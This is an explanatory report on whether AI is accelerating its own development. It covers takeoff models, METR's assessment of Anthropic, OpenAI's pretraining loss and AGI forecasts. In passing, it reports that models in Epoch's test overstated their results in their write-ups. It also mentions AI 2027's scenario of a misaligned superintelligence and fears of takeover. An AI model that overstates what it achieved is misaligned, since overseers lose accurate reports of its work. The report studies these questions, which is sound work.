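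The basic growth equation merges capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, with efficiency, the amount of research that a given number of chips produces on those tasks. It therefore implies that enough mediocre researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model instead treats capability and efficiency separately.

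Ord similarly objects that if A measures efficiency, the equation describes growth in the number of AI workers, not in their intelligence. He regards the result as a lower bound because AI could also work on making itself smarter.

In Tadepalli's model, an explosion needs both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the human tasks hold everything back. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks. Each has its own version of the λ/β ratio, and the smaller one determines whether progress keeps accelerating:

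efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research labour

capability returns = rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth rate of research labour)

The number σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. It is 0 if no substitution is possible, and weak links matter less as it approaches 1.

Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, both above 1, though efficiency only slightly. Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs across the published evidence, and both values were above 1 in 49% of them. That percentage depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so it is not the probability of an explosion. The more robust finding is that efficiency was lower than capability in 80% of the simulations.

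This partly answers the weak-link objection. People can keep doing some tasks forever without preventing an explosion, provided the share of tasks they do shrinks fast enough. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model with which Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for software and hardware research together.

Tadepalli's evidence that the human share is shrinking fast enough is weaker. It comes from METR's time horizons and assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none longer. Combined with the lengths of 96 METR tasks, this assumption implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. But a task can be hard to automate for reasons other than length. Choosing a research direction may take an hour and still be beyond an AI that can complete a week-long software task. If the last tasks left to humans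 are like this, capability returns could be much lower than 3.45.

### Experiments need computing power

Researchers test most ideas in AI by training models, which requires chips. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) in a day. In one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that ran for up to eight hours. If AI matched expert researchers using that many tokens, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million of them. But they would have to share a fixed supply of chips for their experiments, and running them would use up chips that those experiments need.

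Kwa's parameters show how strong this limit could be. At the midpoints of his ranges, α is about 0.21 and ζ about 0.69, so multiplying the labour by 100 would speed up research only 2.6 times. One year's growth in computing power alone would nearly double the speed. With β at its midpoint of 0.65, α/β is about 0.3, so even full automation would not produce an explosion if the supply of chips stopped growing. These numbers are educated guesses, but they show why Kwa can forecast extremely fast progress while giving little support to an explosion from software alone.

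The central disagreement is whether experiments have to get bigger as the best models do. Chan and colleagues report that a 2025 analysis by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, based on limited data, suggests a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments do have to grow. More efficient algorithms would not solve this problem by themselves, because they reduce the compute each experiment needs but also let companies build more powerful models, which would need larger experiments.

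Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI might learn to do this better. But some improvements appear only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains when there is a lot of training computation than when there is little, so a laboratory limited to small experiments might have overlooked it.

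AIs doing research could also reduce their need for computing power by designing more efficient experiments, catching mistakes before an experiment runs, or concentrating on problems they can solve by reasoning. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect companies with abundant AI labour to shift towards such work. This could ease the computing bottleneck considerably, but nobody has measured by how much.

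The objection also affects the estimates of λ/β. Computing power and research staff grew together over the period the estimates cover, so economists may have attributed gains from more chips to software. If so, the ratio would be lower in an intelligence explosion with a fixed supply of chips. Chan and colleagues add that the estimates could be too low, because most leave out improvements after a model's initial training, such as teaching it to use tools.

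### Slow training runs

A frontier training run can take three months or more. If each AI has to finish training before it can help build the next, one round of improvement takes at least three months, however capable the AI becomes.

Ord calls the time for one round the generation time. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers running on ever faster chips. If the first doubling of chip speed took two years, the next would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so chip speed would reach infinity after four years. This result depends on the generation time shrinking towards zero. Ord proves that if the generation time has any fixed minimum, only a finite number of rounds can happen before a given date. Each round adds a finite amount of capability, so the total stays finite too.

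He thinks a takeoff might go through several phases. Growth would accelerate while AI shortens the generation time, settle at a fast but steady percentage rate once AI can't shorten it further, and then level off as the technology reaches its limits.

Minimum generation times make literally infinite progress very unlikely, but they do much less to rule out a dangerously fast takeoff. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) added a fixed delay between making an improvement and using it in research. With a three-month delay and a λ/β ratio of 1.39, software quality (A) never became infinite, but its number of digits eventually doubled about every six months. Ord notes that even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would produce a decade of progress each year.

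Companies can also avoid some of the wait by continuing to improve a model after its initial training and by using more efficient methods to shorten the training itself. Rewriting the software around a model takes only seconds, although Ord expects such quick improvements to run out if the model stays the same. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much any of these workarounds could help.

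### Random timing

The growth equation has no randomness, so it gives a single date for an explosion. Li and colleagues let improvements arrive at random, at an average rate that rises as software gets better. Their model gives a range of possible dates, but whether an explosion happens still depends only on whether λ/β exceeds 1.

They stress that their numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. In one example, they use Chan and colleagues' values for λ and β, assume no delay, and let each improvement double software quality. The average time from full automation to the explosion is then 19 months, with a 5% chance of less than about ten months and a 5% chance of more than 32. The uncertainty stays large relative to the time remaining. Even when the average wait is down to two months, the actual wait can easily be one month or three.

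This matters for safety measures that take a long time to prepare. A developer in this example who wanted a 95% chance of finishing a twelve-month response before the explosion would have to start while the expected doubling time was at least 5.6 months. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, when AI has fully automated the research, so the developer would have to begin before then. Waiting for clear evidence of acceleration would leave less time. By the end of the ninth doubling, only about 9% of the original expected wait would remain.

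Not knowing the ratio adds more uncertainty than random discoveries do. Li and colleagues also drew λ/β from a range that matched one of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, about 0.73 to 2.09. In the 74% of cases where the ratio exceeded 1, the median wait was about 17 months, but 15% of the waits were longer than five years and 7% longer than ten. The long waits came from ratios only slightly above 1, where progress accelerates very slowly.

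### Parameters that lack data

The rate at which AI becomes more efficient is the most valuable input to measure accurately. Existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. Most researchers have measured how efficiently a company can train an AI, but the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently the company can run it.

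Research labour is also hard to count. Ho and Whitfill used the number of people who had published papers in a field. A narrow definition of the field leaves out useful work in neighbouring fields, while a broad one includes irrelevant work. Either mistake changes the ratio if the miscounted group grew at a different rate from the rest.

To model weak links, economists need to know which research tasks resist automation and how much the rest of the work depends on them. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each. It published only the overall shares, so Tadepalli had to rely on METR's tasks. To model the computing bottleneck, economists lack data on how companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers, and on how large an experiment has to be before its result holds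 for a frontier model.

Most of this information exists only inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, want governments to consider requiring companies to report it in a standard form. Ord would also have companies report generation times, with separate figures for initial training and for later training on problems with checkable answers. Better data would narrow the range of plausible takeoffs, but Ord warns that it could not show in advance which one will happen. A ratio above 1 today is evidence that progress will accelerate for a while, but the ratio may fall below 1 later as AI reaches new limits.

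## Has AI already sped up its own development?

AI has probably sped up AI development already, at least at Anthropic. The best evidence comes from METR, which in the autumn of 2026 saw much of the internal data that takeoff models lack. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI's help with the research was probably the main reason. Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

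### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published it on 5 November. Anthropic gave them, among other things, test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power, headcount and algorithmic efficiency, and about 15 interviews with key staff, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR takes no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it access to their models.

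The main public measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes it as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores can't be compared directly with Epoch's. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits a two-piece line and compares the slopes. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

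The result depends partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic can examine. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that the company finished training three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October. An earlier estimate that left out the newest models was 1.7. Mowshowitz notes that one could still describe the record of public models as a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview arrived in April, with no lasting change of speed.

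METR's overall judgement is less precise than the benchmark result. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most of the METR staff on the project hold this view, though they still disagree among themselves. METR's text, which uncutnews.ch republished as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, gives the reasons they had to expect a smaller speedup: ideas get harder to find and progress relies on growing computing power, so a clear acceleration would need a remarkable increase in some other input.

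That input was probably AI labour. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute had not begun to grow faster, and attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it calls that figure very uncertain. If the pace has exactly doubled, an 80% share means that without AI's help, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. Staff said that AI was mostly assisting researchers instead of working autonomously, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

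METR also looked for anything that might halt progress within 12 months, such as a shortage of data, new algorithmic ideas or computing power for experiments, and found no clear bottleneck. It has little confidence in this finding because its picture of the bottlenecks changed several times as more detailed information arrived. The finding also does not show that an intelligence explosion could happen without more chips.

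Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the roughly 100-page report. METR could publish its conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on removed material, and some of them did. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Full publication might not have ended the argument, because much of the hidden evidence can be interpreted in several ways and researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it.

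The assessment still led many people to shorten their timelines, and Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the findings showed that Anthropic had passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

### From faster workers to faster research

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as without AI, but the company's progress had only doubled. Exaggeration in the polls explains part of the gap. But even an accurately measured gain in labour productivity speeds up research by a smaller factor, because AI may help with only part of a researcher's job and because research needs computing power as well as people.

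Kwa worked through both steps using a figure from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa's first step converts code into labour uplift:

labour uplift = M^β

M is the increase in code output, and β is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before AI. (This β differs from those in the earlier equations.) Kwa sets β at 0.5 and assumes that AI helps only with code. The uplift is then 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

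The second step converts labour uplift into the pace of research. Kwa takes a rule from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

pace of research = (labour uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

With computing power held constant, a 2.8-fold uplift makes research about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the pace takes about a 3.5-fold uplift. The table shows the research speeds implied by several estimates of uplift, including two readings of the Slack polls.

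| Assumption | Labour uplift | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| Eight times as much code, all as valuable as before | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code | 2.3 to 2.7 | 1.6 to 1.7 |
| The same, and AI code is 1.83 times as wordy | 1.8 to 2.1 | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| Staff are 12 times as productive at everything | 12 | 3.9 |
| Staff are 12 times as productive at coding only | 3.5 | 2.0 |

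Taken literally, the 12-fold uplift that staff reported would have nearly quadrupled the pace of AI development, which is more than METR thinks likely. If staff were instead describing how much faster they could code, their answer would be consistent with that pace doubling, but nobody has shown that they meant this.

Kwa finds that the first step hardly depends on whether extra code can make up for a lack of other work. If code is of little use without more thinking and planning, researchers would shift their time away from coding. An eightfold rise in code would then require coding to be at least 23 times faster, and the time saved would be large. If code can replace most other work, researchers would code nearly all day, and each hour of coding would need to be only about four times as productive. The uplift is between 2.75 and 3.1 in both cases.

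The quality of the code is a bigger problem. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. AI may use more lines to do the same thing, and the 1.83 in the table is Kwa's "sketchy" estimate from ten developers in early 2025. People also ask AI for programs they would never have bothered to write. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. On the other hand, if the rest of the job became just 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa settles on about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

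The essay *My picture of the present in AI* makes a similar calculation for an earlier, smaller speed-up. It estimates that engineers working 1.6 times as fast increased the overall pace of AI progress by only 15% to 20%. The gain was this small because engineering is only some of the labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress. The rest comes from more data and larger training runs.

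### Why self-reports are weak evidence

In a trial in early 2025, METR randomly decided which tasks experienced open-source programmers could use AI for. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. AI tools have improved enormously since then, so the result no longer shows how AI affects programmers' speed. It still shows that self-reports can be badly wrong, because the programmers were mistaken even about the direction of the effect. Kwa points out that inexperience with AI explained some of the error, and Anthropic's staff are experienced with it.

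Repeating the trial has become difficult because programmers no longer want to work without AI, so METR has turned to surveys, in which technical workers report an uplift of around 2x. METR (2026) describes surveys as cheap but flawed, mainly because people have trouble answering complex quantitative questions accurately. Its 2026 survey asked separately about speed and the value of the work, which can differ a lot if people use AI to finish many tasks that don't matter much.

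In March 2026, 130 Anthropic employees answered a survey, and their median estimate was that Mythos Preview had increased their output fourfold. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a fourfold increase very unlikely. AI would have to be as useful as letting every technical employee fit four hours into each hour, for meetings and thinking as well as coding. Anthropic's own documents also suggest a smaller increase. By Greenblatt's rule, a fourfold increase would have slightly more than doubled the pace of research, but the company said in April that AI's contribution was "well short of" a doubling.

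OpenAI made the question more concrete by asking researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. It reports that the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. A team that can do the same work with agents and 60% of its people has an uplift of about 1.7. This estimate is still based on opinion, and it understates the total effect of AI if researchers expected to fall back on weaker agents instead of none. But researchers may answer more carefully when they have to imagine losing colleagues than when they pick a number in a Slack poll.

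### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic had already used a staff survey as safety evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because most tests of autonomy had by then become too easy to be informative.

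In its original review, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the small sample, the overly coarse answer options, and Anthropic's framing of the questions. Anthropic's summary had also counted one blank answer as a "no". Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research long before automating all of it, which is what METR found at the company nine months later.

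METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. Its own tests had since shown that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and nobody had reported the model automating any of those fields. Based on Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It recommended larger surveys with more detailed answers and measures that would give earlier warning.

METR read both the public and private versions of the August 2026 report and said that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the difference. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report covered events only up to 15 July, so its information was nearly four months old when METR published its assessment in November. If Anthropic was working at twice its former pace, it would have made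 as much progress in that time as it previously made in more than seven months.

### How much research AI can do on its own

Using ratings by its own models, Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Even if the estimate is right, a 26% share is too small to account for a doubling. If Claude did that work without taking up any human time and people moved to the other 74%, the company would get about 1.35 times as much work from each person, and by Greenblatt's rule research would be about 1.2 times as fast. Most of the acceleration would have to come from AI's help with work that people still lead, which is consistent with what staff told METR.

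According to OpenAI's November report, AI agents' success at working independently varied widely by task. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

Agents have done worst at inventing better methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models, which had already seen the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

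METR ran a similar test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two, in 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a recent record. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. METR estimated that a 1% improvement by humans costs roughly $2,500, a very uncertain figure that includes the many hours contestants spent on ideas that failed. One reason to run such tests, according to METR (2026), is that neither self-reports nor the amount of code people write translates easily into research productivity.

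These results count against the idea that AI could already replace AI researchers, but they are weaker evidence against METR's assessment of Anthropic. This is because the models in both tests worked without human guidance and on small budgets, whereas Anthropic's researchers chose the problems and had stronger, unreleased models to help. Both sets of evidence fit McCandlish's summary of METR's view, which is that AI is speeding up the research but can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

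### OpenAI's pretraining record

A second company has published evidence of acceleration. It concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gave the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code, which it had kept out of their training. The loss is:

loss = average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a better model has a lower loss. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 was the first to produce what OpenAI calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model with the 0.76 loss.

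Most of the improvement is recent. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and that the loss began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3. Using the same data, METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the resources used to train it, would suggest a slowdown.

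The sevenfold figure exaggerates the change in AI progress as a whole. Between 2023 and late 2025, OpenAI improved its models mainly through later stages of training and by teaching them to reason step by step. Neither shows up in pretraining loss, so the earlier rate is a very low baseline. The measurement is also open to doubt. OpenAI appears to have changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which affects the average loss per token, and it admits that the test set is small. Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

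OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation, though AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. The record is therefore better evidence that progress sped up than that AI caused the speedup.

### Explanations other than AI assistance

Progress has sped up before without much help from AI. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A near-doubling of the pace therefore does not by itself show that AI is responsible.

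Nearly all of METR's comparison period falls after April 2024, so the new acceleration can't simply be the old one counted twice. But METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the doubling could be a return to a more normal pace.

Human discoveries explain some of the acceleration. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on Mythos Preview, Anthropic interviewed the people behind the model's advances and concluded that they had made them without significant help from AI. The essay also suggests that Anthropic may have trained the model with more computing power. METR rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the overall acceleration, but agrees that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. The case for AI's contribution therefore depends heavily on later models,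 about which the public knows least.

Some of the acceleration may also be specific to the tests. Anthropic's index covers mostly tasks with checkable answers, so scores could rise faster than usefulness. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work at OpenAI and Google supports this concern, but he had little comparable data from Anthropic. However, METR found evidence that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

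How long the faster pace lasts should help distinguish these explanations. A single human discovery would produce a jump and then a return to the old rate. If AI assistance is the main cause, the pace should stay high and probably rise as each new model helps build the next. Anthropic's unreleased models from July to October fit the AI-assistance pattern better, although a run of human discoveries would look much the same over so few months.

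## When do forecasters expect advanced AI, and how accurate have they been?

In late 2026, published forecasts for the arrival of advanced AI ranged from 2027 to the second half of the century. Some forecasters moved their dates earlier within days of METR's report on Anthropic. Six months before, a large expert panel had given dates decades later than theirs. It is too early to score most AGI forecasts, but many short-range forecasts of AI progress have reached their target dates, and most of those that were wrong predicted slower progress than actually occurred.

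### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The panel also includes about 60 superforecasters, named for their unusually accurate predictions of geopolitical events, and about 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's white paper, says the project aims to map the full range of views about AI and the reasons people hold them.

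The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

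The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, experts gave a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date is the median only within the 80%, so the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. This is halfway between 50% and 75%, so if the probability rises evenly between the dates for those two figures, the unconditional median is 2057 or 2058.

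| Year | Chance by then, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2057–58 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

These overall figures are approximate because they combine the medians from two questions, and the panellist who gave the median answer to one may not have given the median answer to the other.

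The same experts expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and superforecasters expected this by 2028. Even assuming AGI arrives this century, the experts therefore expected a gap of about two decades between that milestone and AGI.

Panellists had come to expect a somewhat larger impact from AI over the previous nine months. LEAP asked them twice to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the panellists changed their rating by less than a point.

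### Problems with LEAP's questions

The AGI question is about when most panellists will agree that AGI exists, rather than when it will exist. LEAP uses such questions so that it can score forecasters later even if people still disagree in 2040 about whether AGI has arrived. A panellist who expects AGI in 2035 and thinks colleagues will need three years to accept it should therefore answer 2038. In a footnote, the institute also described the milestone as AI that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, and anyone who had it in mind would probably have given a later date.

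A question in LEAP's first wave described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each as the best match. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, although it was an estimate of how many panellists would choose that scenario.

The two numbers can differ a lot. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to vote that it happened if it does, and 15% to vote that it happened even if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the share voting for rapid progress is then 0.23 × 80% + 0.77 × 15%, or about 30%. The institute corrected its wording after critics pointed out the mistake, but it can't recover what each person meant. At least one superforecaster admitted answering the wrong question.

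Critics also objected that even the "slow" scenario was ambitious. In it, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots could load the dishwasher in some homes. Anyone who expected less progress had no slower scenario to choose. One of the white paper's authors, who was not speaking for the institute, replied that the slow scenario also covered slower outcomes because the question asked for the "best matching" scenario, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true.

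Such problems could shift LEAP's AGI date considerably, as wording differences did in earlier surveys of AI researchers. But even a date fifteen years earlier would be much later than the earliest forecasts.

### How the AI Futures Project's dates have moved

The AI Futures Project became well known in April 2025 for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story in which AI accelerates its own development and becomes a misaligned superintelligence by the end of 2027. The group considered the story close to the most likely course of events but faster than its median forecasts. The median can be later than the most likely date because AI might arrive very late but can't arrive before today, which gives the distribution a long tail of late dates. Eli Lifland's median for a milestone slightly more demanding than the Automated Coder was 2030.

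The group's dates have since moved in both directions.

| Forecast made | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder in late 2029 | Automated Coder in 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 | Automated Coder in mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier than in April | Slightly earlier than in April |
| November 2026 | SAR likely in 2027 | SAR likely in 2027 |

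The April changes came mostly from METR's time horizons. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change alone removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), which brings the date forward by about six months at four months per doubling.

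By August the group had become unhappy with relying on a target that nobody knew how to set. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added forecasts from company revenue and from coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes programmers. They preferred coding uplift because they were less uncertain about the level an Automated Coder would require. Their simplest version assumes that the extra speed, uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals:

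time to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The extra speed, which is the uplift minus 1, then has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would give November 2027. The group also stated that its forecasts assume AI companies go as fast as the technology allows.

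On 10 November, five days after METR published its report, the group announced that all its forecasters expected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's findings that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, then tried several ways of forecasting when a SAR would arrive.

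| Method | Assumption | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at directing research keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's research tasks keep moving to higher levels of automation at the recent rate | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | Each extra point on the capabilities index speeds up research by more than the last | July or December 2027 |
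| Labour uplift | The productivity gains that staff report keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Software alone can cause an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 count | February 2027 (median) |

The first two methods in the table leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their dates may be too late. The labour-uplift method's date may be too early, because staff tend to exaggerate their productivity gains. The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, since most of them depend on data from Anthropic. If METR has overestimated the speed-up at Anthropic, several of these dates will be wrong.

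Another weakness of the filtered model is that it keeps only unusually fast simulations from a model that had not anticipated METR's result. If the model was wrong about why progress would speed up, those simulations may be a poor guide to what happens next. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, they got later dates, because this requirement implied slower growth in the months before November. They could not firmly conclude where the model had gone wrong.

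### Other forecasts and the sceptics

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to contribute. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reported in February that Metaculus users expected "weakly general AI" in February 2028 and "general AI" in July 2033. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) gives the Metaculus forecast for AGI as a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, and puts the 2020 median at about fifty years away. All these figures predate METR's report.

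Paul Christiano, who made the case for a gradual takeoff in 2018, now gives some of the shortest timelines. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as giving about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. Christiano said he had changed his mind because of AI's recent results in mathematics and computer science and recent evidence that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. In a Toronto lecture that month, he asked what would happen if machine learning research saw the same surge as mathematics, though he acknowledged that machine learning research is messier and needs more computing power (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but the publisher notes in its introduction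 to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) that he speaks only for himself.

Others have changed their forecasts less. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as expected rather than just possible. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match or exceed the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* (2026).

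Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then became uneasy about the conclusions people drew from them. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines often doubt the next step, from a SAR to a TED-AI, because an AI that excels at AI research may still lack data about law, medicine or management. METR's report has no evidence on that step. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments caused some of the acceleration.

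Naam also objects that the forecasts imply that by next year AI should be able to do tasks that take people years, which does not fit the much shorter task lengths he gives for real work at OpenAI and Google. He does not blame the forecasters, who had no such data when they built their models, but thinks they should use it now. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most people who fear an AI takeover still think the extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

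| Forecaster | Forecast made | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 33% within a year, without a slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35% to 65% before 2028, without a slowdown |
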